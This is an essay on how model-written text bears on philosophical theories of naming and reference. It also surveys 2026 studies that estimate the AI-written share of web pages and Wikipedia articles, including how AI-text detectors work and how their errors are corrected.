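A chain can also go wrong when everyone has the right intentions. The British philosopher Gareth Evans made this point in 1973 with the name "Madagascar", which had belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as his informants did, so Kripke's condition seems to hold and the name should still refer to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the 16th century, more than two hundred years after Marco Polo's book. On that dating, Polo's mistake did not change the reference by itself, and later speakers had to adopt it. Kripke replied briefly that these speakers' intention to talk about the island overrode the older intention to preserve the reference.

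Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. If most of what people believe about Peano came from his life, through however many garbled reports, then the name refers to him even if none of those beliefs fits him. Evans judged dominance by the amount of information a source contributes, but also by how much of the person's life that information covers and why speakers care about its source.

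On Evans's view, text written by models could change what a name refers to. Suppose that people associate ten facts with the frog's name. Three come from the biologist's frog, and the other seven come from a more common relative, whose call, diet and colouring models used to fill gaps in her description. The relative may then be the dominant source, and the name may now refer to it, though no one intended the change. A thousand accurate copies of the biologist's description would have no such effect, because all the information in them comes from her frog. For Evans, the referent therefore depends on what share of the information comes from something else, regardless of who wrote it down.

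In later work (1982), Evans divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers can meet the thing, recognise it again and feed new information about it to the community. Consumers rely on what producers have supplied, but they still fully count as using the name. Everybody alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models are consumers too. They have stored the information that goes with a name, but they depend on people for the contact with its bearer that keeps the name tied to it. His version of the view drops Evans's further requirement that a speaker intend to take part in a particular naming practice.

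Grindrod also raises the possibility that models could change a naming practice if they had enough influence. Consumers normally leave a practice as they find it, but he imagines an influential ancient historian who changes one by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle. He does not say how much influence this would take, but models that wrote most of what people read about a subject would presumably have more than any one historian.

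### Grounding a name more than once

Devitt's explanation of Madagascar keeps Kripke's chains but gives them many starting points. The problem he describes in *Historical causal theories* is that a name's reference can change, although the historical fact of what it was first given to cannot. His solution is that people ground a name again whenever perceiving its bearer leads them to use it. Parents ground a baby's name when they choose it, and so does everyone who later greets the child by it. The reference changes when the pattern of these groundings changes. After enough sailors had called the island "Madagascar" while looking at it, the groundings in the island outweighed any that remained in the mainland.

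A single odd use does not have this effect. In one of Devitt's examples, a journalist watches General Westmoreland during the Vietnam War and remarks that Napoleon is inventing his body count. The journalist has Westmoreland in mind, but "Napoleon" still stands for Napoleon, because the journalist is exploiting an established convention for the name.

A model trained only on text has perceived nothing, so when it writes about the frog, it borrows the name and adds no groundings. The biologist adds some when she returns to the forest and measures ten more frogs. A student who examines the specimen in the museum jar probably does too. It is less clear whether seeing a photograph adds a grounding. Devitt says that perception can fix a name's reference "directly or indirectly", which might cover a reader who sees a picture of the frog, but it would be a stretch to include one who has only read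 about it.

### An old name and a drifting description

After ten generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before, "Peano" very likely still refers to Peano. If Koch is right that design can replace intention, the name keeps its referent through ten models as well as through one. Training on model output can remove rarer details, but even if the only surviving information was that Peano was an Italian mathematician, Evans could still count Peano as its source. On Evans's view, the name is at risk if models fill the gaps with facts about somebody more famous. On Devitt's view, it is particularly safe. Peano died in 1932, so although nobody can ground the name in him again, nobody is likely to meet another man and mistake him for Peano.

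A name for something that people still encounter is more exposed. Imagine that models describe a medicinal herb slightly differently in each generation, until the description matches a common weed. Readers then begin to pick the weed and call it by the herb's name. If they go on long enough, the name comes to refer to the weed on all three accounts, but at different times:

- For Kripke, the name stands for the herb until the pickers' intention to talk about the plant in their hands overrides the intention to keep the old reference.
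- For Devitt, it changes as uses of the name in front of the weed come to outweigh uses in front of the herb.
- For Evans, it could change before anybody goes outdoors, if the models took their details from reports about the weed. If the description came to match the weed only through random copying errors, the weed is not the source of the information, and nothing changes until people examine the plant and add what they find.

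Eliot Michaelson has defended another position, which Grindrod calls futurism, that a word's reference can depend on what happens after someone says it. A page written today about the herb might then turn out to have been about the weed, because of how later readers and models used the name.

### One frog and a thousand pages

For Kripke, the new species is an easy case. The biologist named it with the animal in front of her, and the thousand pages only lengthen the chain leading back to that naming. Evans would need to know where each piece of information came from. The figure of 42 millimetres is wrong, but it is a garbled version of a measurement of this frog, so it counts towards the name referring to this frog. A colour that a model took from a related species counts against that, even if the colour happens to be right.

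On Devitt's account, the name seems less secure than this. Suppose the biologist and two colleagues have used it thirty times while looking at the frog. A model-written travel guide then illustrates the name with a picture of a common relative, and 500 hikers report sightings of the relative under the rare frog's name. The model didn't ground the name itself, but it led people to ground it 500 times in the wrong animal. Devitt gives no formula for when a pattern of groundings has changed. The scientific name would probably keep its referent, because zoologists can check the specimen in the jar, but the hikers' use of the name might well shift to the relative. A word like "horse" is in far less danger, because people have used it in the presence of horses millions of times.

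### An author who never existed

Now suppose that a model invents a historian called Elvira Tansley-Roe and a thousand pages repeat her name. Anyone who traces the chain back arrives at a string of model output, with no person at the other end. Copying cannot supply one, so for both Kripke and Devitt the name is empty after a thousand pages just as it was after the first. (Real papers do cite invented works, which raises the separate problem of how those citations spread.)

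The sentences on these pages may still be meaningful. Sainsbury describes negative free logic, in which every simple sentence containing a name without a bearer is false. "Tansley-Roe was born in Leeds" is then false, and the denial that she was born in Leeds is true. Other philosophers hold that such sentences are neither true nor false. On either view, the pages' simple claims about her are not true, even if all the pages agree.

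A name isn't empty just because a model made it up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had ever called him that.

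On Evans's view, if the biography of Tansley-Roe consisted mostly of garbled facts about one real historian, she could be the dominant source, and the name would refer to her. If the details came from two hundred different people, no source would dominate and the name would refer to nobody.

### An object that a machine names

An automated observatory could detect a faint moving point, calculate its orbit, find it again the following night and publish a name for it without anyone looking at the images. Even if other models wrote everything that people later read about the object, the name's connection to it would still seem at least as strong as the one between the biologist and her frog.

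Koch holds that models cannot name things by pointing, since they lack direct contact with the world, but could in principle name them by description. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of letting "Alfred" name the first person to buy a copy of the book. The observatory could do the same with a position and an orbit. Koch's reason for excluding pointing doesn't apply there, because the telescope puts the system in contact with the object. Whether naming needs an intention remains open. Lederman and Mahowald consider the suggestion that, because a thermometer's makers intended its numbers to be temperatures, it can indicate a temperature nobody has thought about. They doubt that this explains new names in model output, since two teams might build the same model for quite different purposes.

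Devitt describes grounding in terms of persons and perception, so whether a detector's response can ground a name depends on whether it counts as perceiving. If it does not, the name would start out like "Jack the Ripper", which refers to whoever fits a description, and would first be grounded when an astronomer examined the object. The case is easier for Evans, because the object is plainly the source of the information. A system that can find the object again and report new facts about it also does much of what a producer does, and the astronomers who only read its reports are consumers. Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers depends on their having only text.

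Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models whose training links perception and action, so that some internal states are kept because they help the system act successfully. They consider such states good candidates for representing things in the world. They also ask which part would do the representing in a system that combines a model with tools and memory. In the observatory, it might be the program that tracks the point, while the language model that writes the announcement only takes the name from that program.

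### When the experts have gone

Putnam's speakers rely on experts to tell an elm from a beech. Suppose the last of those experts has died and people use model-written tree guides instead. Devitt quotes Putnam as allowing the experts to be "distant from me in space and even in time". If dead botanists still count as experts, "elm" still refers to elms, even though no living person could say which trees those are.

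If only living experts count, either nobody is left to defer to or speakers defer to the guides. If they defer to the guides, a guide that mixed up the two trees would not be wrong, because the guides would determine what the words mean. That is hard to accept, because the trees and the pressed specimens would still exist, and if someone sorted them again and compared them with the old botanical descriptions, most people would say she had found an error in the guides. The version of Putnam's view that includes past experts therefore seems better.

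Devitt does not require speakers to defer to anyone, but on his account losing the experts would still do damage. People would go on seeing elms and beeches, and with no one to correct them, they would call some of the beeches "elms." This would ground the word in beeches as well, and it might eventually refer to both. "Aristotle" has kept its referent for more than two thousand years without a living producer, which is encouraging for names whose bearers nobody can meet. "Elm" is different because people can still come across other trees and mistake them for elms.

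### How much contact reference needs

Reference is most robust on Lederman and Mahowald's account and on Kripke's account with Koch's replacement for the speaker's intention. Both require contact with the thing, or a description that picks it out, only when someone introduces the name. After that, machines can write any share of the text and the name will keep its referent, unless the name is transferred to something else. Taken literally, Kripke's condition also requires speakers who can form intentions, so people may have to keep using the name.

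Evans's and Devitt's accounts of how reference shifts make continuing contact with the referent more important. A name can keep its referent without such contact, as "Peano" does. But for Evans, new observations keep the right thing dominant among the sources of information associated with the name, and for Devitt, new encounters keep the name grounded in the right thing when people might otherwise attach it to a lookalike. An instrument can probably supply this contact on Evans's account, but on Devitt's that depends on what counts as perception. On Putnam's account, speakers need experts, though those experts may not need to be alive.

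Floridi and colleagues set the strictest requirement for human contact, since they hold that all grounding in models comes from humans. A corpus of model output would contain that grounding only second-hand, and if models can lose grounding but not add any, each generation could have less. Under most of the other accounts, however, the frog's name can still refer to the frog even if nobody could recover the frog's length from the corpus.

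## How much of the written record is AI-written?

By the best estimates of 2026, AI-written text makes up a minority of existing web pages and about half of newly published English articles. Most of the evidence concerns the web, because Common Crawl and the Internet Archive let researchers draw large samples of it. Published figures range from about 7% to 50%, but they measure different things. Some cover all pages that exist at a given time (the stock), and others cover only newly published pages (the flow). Some researchers counted any page that a model edited, while others looked for sites that a model wrote almost entirely.

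### The stock of existing pages

The most careful estimate of how much existing text is AI-written comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It counts a page as AI-written if a model generated or edited its text, and excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages were AI-written by this definition, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

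An estimated 32.8% of pages written only in English contained AI-written text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. Pages of 300 words or more were about twice as likely to contain AI-written text as pages under 150 words.

The share also depends on how well connected a site is. The researchers measured this with PageRank, which gives a site a high score if many other high-scoring sites link to it. Among the roughly 900 most central domains, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI-written text. In the least central tier, which holds 90% of all domains, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers consist mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. These two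 tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of address explain very little of the gap between the most and least central sites.

If the biologist published her description of the frog on a university website, it is in a part of the web where people still write nearly everything. The thousand model-written pages about the frog are probably on less central sites. Over the whole period, someone clicking links at random would have spent about 30% of their time on the most central sites, which held only about 4% of the pages. Readers who follow links therefore see less AI-written text than a count of pages suggests.

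Search engines also send readers to AI-written sites. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles from the advice site wikiHow. They looked for sites where a model had written most or all of the informational prose, with little human input. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

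Many of the sites exist to earn money from advertising. In one group, 18 sites shared a single advertising account and carried more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait.

### The flow of new pages

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated what share of new web pages is AI-written. They sampled web addresses that first entered the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the longest paragraph. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

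Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT. The overall figure is lower partly because many pages are too old for a chatbot to have written them. But only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages may differ from the others in more than age.

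The highest of the main estimates comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were primarily AI-generated. The share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and has stayed close to 50% since.

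Graphite's figure is well above the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found, even though Graphite counted only pages that were mostly AI-generated, while Dolezal and colleagues also counted AI-assisted text. The most likely explanation is that the two studies sampled different kinds of pages. Graphite kept only articles and list articles with markup that identifies them as articles to search engines. Businesses that want search traffic have a reason to publish such pages in bulk. Dolezal and colleagues also included other new pages, as long as they had a long enough paragraph.

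He and Govindan classified whole sites and found that 7.3% of 117,069 English sites that Common Crawl had archived since 2020 consisted mostly of model-written prose. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022, 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025, and 20.9% among those from early 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites, and the study's detector misses text from several recent models.

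| Study | Sample | What counts as AI-written | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Existing pages, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram | 35% |
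| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Primarily generated | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Most or all prose on the site generated | Binoculars | 20.9% |

Professional publishers seem to use less AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Roughly 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

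### Has the web become less accurate?

A large share of AI-written text does not necessarily mean a large share of false statements. Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, then paid 50 people to look for evidence for or against them. The proportion of refuted claims was no higher in months with more AI-written text (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27). Most of the US adults they surveyed believed the opposite.

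This is only partly reassuring. Each checker handled claims from five articles, so together they checked at most 250 articles, or about eight per monthly sample. A test of that size could easily miss a modest rise in errors. It also counted a claim as false only if reliable evidence contradicted it. If a model invents the colour of the frog's eggs and a checker finds nothing published about them, the checker will choose "not enough evidence", and the invention will not count as an error. The test is therefore a poor measure of how many statements have lost their grounding without contradicting anything on record.

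The same study did find a loss of variety. Pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI-written text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004), and AI-written pages were on average 33% more similar to each other than other pages were. AI-written pages were also much more cheerful in tone. The study found no statistically significant evidence that writing styles were converging. The monthly correlation cannot separate the effect of AI writing from other changes on the web over those three years, but the direct comparison between the two kinds of page also suggests that AI writing reduces variety.

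### How detectors work

Nobody knows who wrote most of the pages in these samples, so all the studies rely on detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a text is AI-written. The two main types of detector make different mistakes.

Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan chose, uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Model-written text tends to have low perplexity, because models mostly choose tokens to which other models also assign high probability. But perplexity also depends on the subject. A description of a new frog contains unusual words whether a person or a model wrote it. Binoculars therefore runs two language models and divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how badly one model predicts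 the tokens the other would choose. An unusual subject tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio is a better guide to authorship than perplexity alone. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text.

Building such a detector requires no examples of AI-written text, so it is easy to use on text from any model. But it can misclassify famous human-written text as AI-written. He and Govindan found that their method flagged a site hosting the Bible, which language models predict easily because it appears so often in their training data.

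The other type is a trained classifier. Developers collect texts of known origin and adjust a model until it separates the human ones from the rest. Open Pangram is a small language model trained this way on human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Such a classifier can pick up habits of wording and punctuation. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes became about twice as frequent between early 2023 and early 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release, though many people also use them.

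Classifiers are better than Binoculars at recognising mixed authorship. In a benchmark of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. But a classifier can fail on text unlike its training examples. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when almost no AI-written text was on the web, apparently because of the templates some sites used.

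Even a small error rate makes it risky to judge a single text. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches every AI-written site, about one in six of the sites it flags will be human-written. For a large sample, however, researchers can estimate these errors and correct for them.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

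The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the proportion of human texts that it leaves alone. If p is the true share of AI-written pages and q is the share that the detector flags, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the AI-written pages that it catches, and the second covers the human pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

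p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 7% of a set of non-English pages. It wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, so its specificity is 0.99, and its sensitivity is 0.363, Open Pangram's result on a benchmark of non-English text. The formula gives an AI-written share of 0.06 / 0.353, or about 17%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, about 1,700 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag 617 of those plus 83 of the 8,300 human-written pages, for a total of 700. The true share is more than twice the flagged share because the detector misses nearly two thirds of the AI-written pages.

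The estimate depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity. Pangram's commercial detector caught 70.8% of the same benchmark texts. If the detector in the example had the same sensitivity, a flagged share of 7% would imply a true share of only 8.6%.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction. Its authors estimated false-positive rates from 30 crawls made before 2022, assuming that people had written nearly all the text in them. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages, and it flagged only two. They estimated sensitivity from text of known origin, largely generated by 2023 models, and allowed both the false-positive rates and the sensitivity to change once after 2021.

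Under most alternative assumptions, the estimate for August 2026 stays between 22.3% and 24.2%. It rises to 27.7% if the error rates are held constant, but that version fits the data much worse. The estimate for pages with no English is less certain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4%.

The study's published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once. The study also included a small trial in which specificity could keep drifting, and the final share then fell anywhere between 9% and 22%. If a detector flags more pages each year, there may be more AI-written pages, or the detector may be mislabeling more human ones, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which. The trial also produced a late decline in AI-written text, which is hard to believe given the other studies, but the true uncertainty is still wider than the published interval.

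On web pages, the researchers' model estimated that the sensitivity and specificity of the second detector, Binoculars, summed to nearly 1, so its flags carried almost no information. The estimate of 24% therefore depends mainly on Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector, and Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial one from the same company, so these studies are not fully independent. Graphite's results are useful here because GPTZero and Copyleaks, which come from other companies, showed much the same trend as Pangram.

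### Why two studies of English pages differ threefold

Bestvater and colleagues found AI-written text on 10% of English pages in July 2026. A month later, another study's corrected estimate for English-only pages was 32.8%. Both studies ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, so the difference must come from what they did before and after running it.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from which pages they counted. The higher estimate leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and only 58% of Common Crawl's captures across all languages and years were long enough to qualify. Pew Research Center's methodology mentions no minimum length. If about 58% of English captures qualified, and none of the others contained AI-written text, then 32.8% of the qualifying pages would be about 19% of all English captures.

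The detector was also given different text. Pew Research Center used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which keep the wording of a page but remove its code and images. For the higher estimate, a program extracted the main text and removed menus and other standard parts of the page. The detector may well give a short AI-written article a lower score when the text also includes a menu, a cookie notice and a footer.

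The studies also used different cut-offs. Pew Research Center counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which it chose to match a commercial version of Pangram. At that setting, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In the larger study, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter setup wrongly flags fewer human-written pages, but it probably also misses more AI-written ones. Pew reported the flagged share without correction, while the larger study corrected for both kinds of error.

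*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19% of all English captures if nobody extracted the main text first. The paper says this range brackets Pew Research Center's 10%, but 10% is below the range. Skipping extraction still accounts for most of the gap between the paper's figure and Pew's, and the cut-off may explain the rest.

Both figures are valid because they measure different things. A random English page from the archive has perhaps a one in ten chance of containing obvious AI writing. The higher figure is probably the better guide to training data, because developers usually extract the main text and discard very short pages, as the Olmo team did. Developers' other filters may raise or lower the share.

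### Recent models that open detectors miss

In April 2025, He and Govindan generated 45 test sites with an AI tool from the website company Wix, and their method recognised nearly all of them. In September 2026, they generated 67 more with the tool's new version, and the method recognised none. The new pages had a median score of 0.97 on Binoculars, an open detector, which is typical of human writing, compared with 0.86 for the old ones. The best of the other open detectors they tried missed up to 43% of the new sites.

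They then generated seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The method missed every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed at most 29% of the sites by each of the other three models, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Pangram's commercial detector still worked, correctly classifying all 660 posts sampled from the new Wix sites and all 660 human-written pages from 2014. But running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The 20.9% for early 2026 is therefore a lower bound, and the apparent fall from 25.0% a year earlier may only mean that more site owners had switched to newer models.

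He and Govindan did not report a test of Open Pangram on these models. If it misses their text as well, the 24% for the stock is too low, because the detector's sensitivity was measured mostly on older output. The plateau in Graphite's data is harder to explain this way, because its three commercial detectors missed at most 4.9% of articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite did not test articles that a person had rewritten from a model's draft, which might be harder to recognise. Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers finding that AI-generated articles do badly in search results.

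### When would half of all pages be AI-written?

In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of the stock of pages was AI-written, and that share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 50% in late 2029. English-only pages, at 32.8% and growing by 10.8 points a year, would reach 50% in spring 2028. Pages with no English, at 17.0% and growing by 4.8 points a year, would reach it in 2033.

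These dates are arithmetic, not a forecast. The growth rate nearly doubled within the few years of data, and using the earlier rate of 4.6 points a year would move the overall date from late 2029 to 2032. If half of all new pages are AI-written and old pages stay online unchanged, the AI-written share of all pages online can approach 50% but never pass it. It could go higher only if the AI-written share of new pages started rising again, human-written pages disappeared faster than AI-written ones, or people used models to rewrite old pages. If detectors fail to keep up with new models, the measured share could even fall while the true share rises.

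Earlier predictions were much higher. In 2022, a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, cited an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. That estimate included images and video, so studies of text cannot test it directly, but the share of text that is AI-written is still far below 90%. *Dream machine* (2026) says that between 90% and 99% of content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by 2030, and attributes this to the market research firm Grand View Research and to a Gartner projection in a 2025 Europol briefing. On the straight line above, the share of pages would be about 59% at the end of 2030. To reach 90% by then, it would have to grow by about 15 points a year, nearly twice the recent rate.

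### What a crawl leaves out

Common Crawl cannot reach text behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks its crawler, which excludes much of social media. Paywalled pages are probably also underrepresented. Single posts, comments and reviews are usually too short for a detector even when a crawler can reach them, so the estimates above describe longer web texts.

Much of the written record was never on the open web. Including the centuries of library books that people wrote before language models existed would lower the AI-written share. Including stored chatbot conversations would raise it, since a model wrote every reply. Private emails and messages could move it either way, and outsiders can't sample them. There are separate estimates for Wikipedia and scholarly papers, but nobody has a figure for the whole written record. A developer who trains on licensed books or users' chatbot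 conversations may therefore have a very different AI-written share from the 24% in Common Crawl.

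## What is AI-written text doing to Wikipedia?

Wikipedia has more influence on language models than its small share of the web suggests. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, call it a standard source of training data because it covers so many subjects, volunteers curate it, and its licence allows reuse. Chatbots also consult it while they answer. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, reports in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that chatbots take in new edits so quickly that people with something to promote now target even obscure articles.

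Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* (2026) counts 7.6 billion citations in AI answers collected for 977 accounts, and only 0.39% link to Wikipedia. The monthly share fell from 1.42% in May 2025 to 0.22% in July 2026. Limy's clients are presumably more interested in products than in general knowledge, so the share could be much higher for encyclopedic questions. A model can also reproduce Wikipedia content from its training data without citing anything.

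### What a footnote does

Wikipedia's core rule on evidence is verifiability. A claim should have a published source, and a reader should be able to find the claim in that source. Editors may not add their own observations. The biologist who measured the frog at 24 millimetres could not add that figure from her notebook. She would have to publish it first, and then anyone could cite it.

Citing sources can keep Wikipedia articles grounded in evidence even when their editors have never seen the things they write about. A researcher measures something with calipers and publishes the figure in a journal. An editor then copies the figure into the article, and the footnote documents that last step.

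But the rule covers only the last step, from the source to the article. If the journal misprinted the length as 42 millimetres, 42 is verifiable even though it is wrong. If an editor cites a travel guide that a model wrote from guesswork, the reader will find the claim in the guide, but the claim isn't based on any measurement. Editors therefore also judge whether a source is reliable, which gets harder when model-written pages look professional. The last step can also fail, because an editor can cite a reliable source that doesn't contain the claim.

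### The Brazilian aardvark

Sometimes the source cited in a Wikipedia article got its information from Wikipedia. This circular sourcing is older than language models. Eric Randall described the best-known case in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

In July 2008, a 17-year-old student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He cited no source, because he had invented the name after he and his brother mistook coatis for aardvarks at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. It later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago. By 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 article in the *Telegraph*, a national newspaper, as a source for the name.

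Repetition can make a nickname true. Once enough people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark, it is also known by that name. But most errors, such as listing a 24-millimetre frog as 42 millimetres long, remain errors however often people repeat them.

Randall could trace the name to Breves because Wikipedia keeps a dated history of every edit, and searches turned up no earlier use. Language models make this kind of tracing harder. A model can reword a Wikipedia sentence on a thousand pages without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor who finds one of those pages may take it for an independent source. AI-written text also gets copied within Wikipedia. Some of Wiki Education's students started their work by copying a section from an existing article, and a detector flagged it because somebody else had already added AI-written text there.

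### How many articles are AI-written?

Brooks and colleagues collected 2,909 English articles of at least 100 words created in August 2024. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, and set each to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when AI-written text was rare. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% of expected false alarms gives 4.36%, which Brooks and colleagues treat as a lower bound because they did not estimate how many AI-written articles the detectors missed. Binoculars flagged 96. The flags from the two detectors overlapped on 45 new articles and on none of the older ones, so those 45 are very likely AI-written.

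Some of the 45 flagged articles were advertisements. One described an English country house with supposedly notable former residents. A moderator found that nearly all the article's links were dead, that one was labeled "fictional", and that the house was for sale. In another case, a user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and an hour later created an article about an uprising in it. Moderators deleted the pages and banned the user. But some flagged articles had good citations and seemed to come from knowledgeable hobbyists who used a model to write. Three others were translations, which their authors had disclosed.

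The estimate of 4.36% is far below Graphite's figures for new English articles on the web, and it covers only new Wikipedia articles. According to Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*, English Wikipedia grew from 5.9 million articles at the start of 2020 to 6.9 million at the start of 2025, or about 200,000 a year. If one in twenty of the articles added in 2023 and 2024 were AI-written, they would make up about 20,000 articles, or 0.3% of the total. This rough figure leaves out AI-written passages in older articles.

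The best later data come from Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Staff ran Pangram's commercial AI detector on the 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. The detector flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. None of these predated ChatGPT's release, and the flagged share rose from term to term. Most participants are students whose work staff watch closely, so these figures do not show the current share for Wikipedia as a whole.

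### Real sources that do not contain the claim

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles against their sources. Only 7% of the articles, or about a dozen, had invented references, though the staff had expected to find many. More than two-thirds failed verification because they had plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

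An invented reference lacks referential grounding. If the reference is real but does not contain the claim, the sentence citing it lacks evidential grounding. That sentence may still be true, but a reader cannot tell from the source.

An editor can expose an invented title by searching a library catalogue, but has to obtain and read a real book to check that it supports the text, which can take a lot of work. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited German and French publications. Both existed, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

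Wiki Education's check gives no failure rate for articles that Pangram did not flag, and students have always misattributed some claims without a model's help. Wiki Education also has no good way to measure how much AI-written text the detector misses. Pangram may never flag articles by careful editors who check and rewrite a model's draft, so the failure rate probably describes pasted chatbot text better than all writing done with a model's help. Pangram's maker also provides the detector to Wiki Education as in-kind support. Still, the staff reached their verdicts by reading the sources, and a failure rate above two-thirds is too high to dismiss as ordinary carelessness.

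The flagged articles are from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. At an event in September 2026, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down." At the same event, the art historian Oliver Wunsch said he had found verification failures in every student text that Pangram flagged. He also noticed that chatbots tend to use free web pages over books and paywalled scholarship.

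Warnings seem to help. Wiki Education began emailing participants whenever Pangram flagged their edits, and in the autumn of 2025 only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the 25% or so that staff had expected from the earlier trend. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of student work, most of it in practice drafts, peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, but a student can restore it, whether or not AI wrote it, by quoting the source passage that supports each claim.

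### Editions with few speakers

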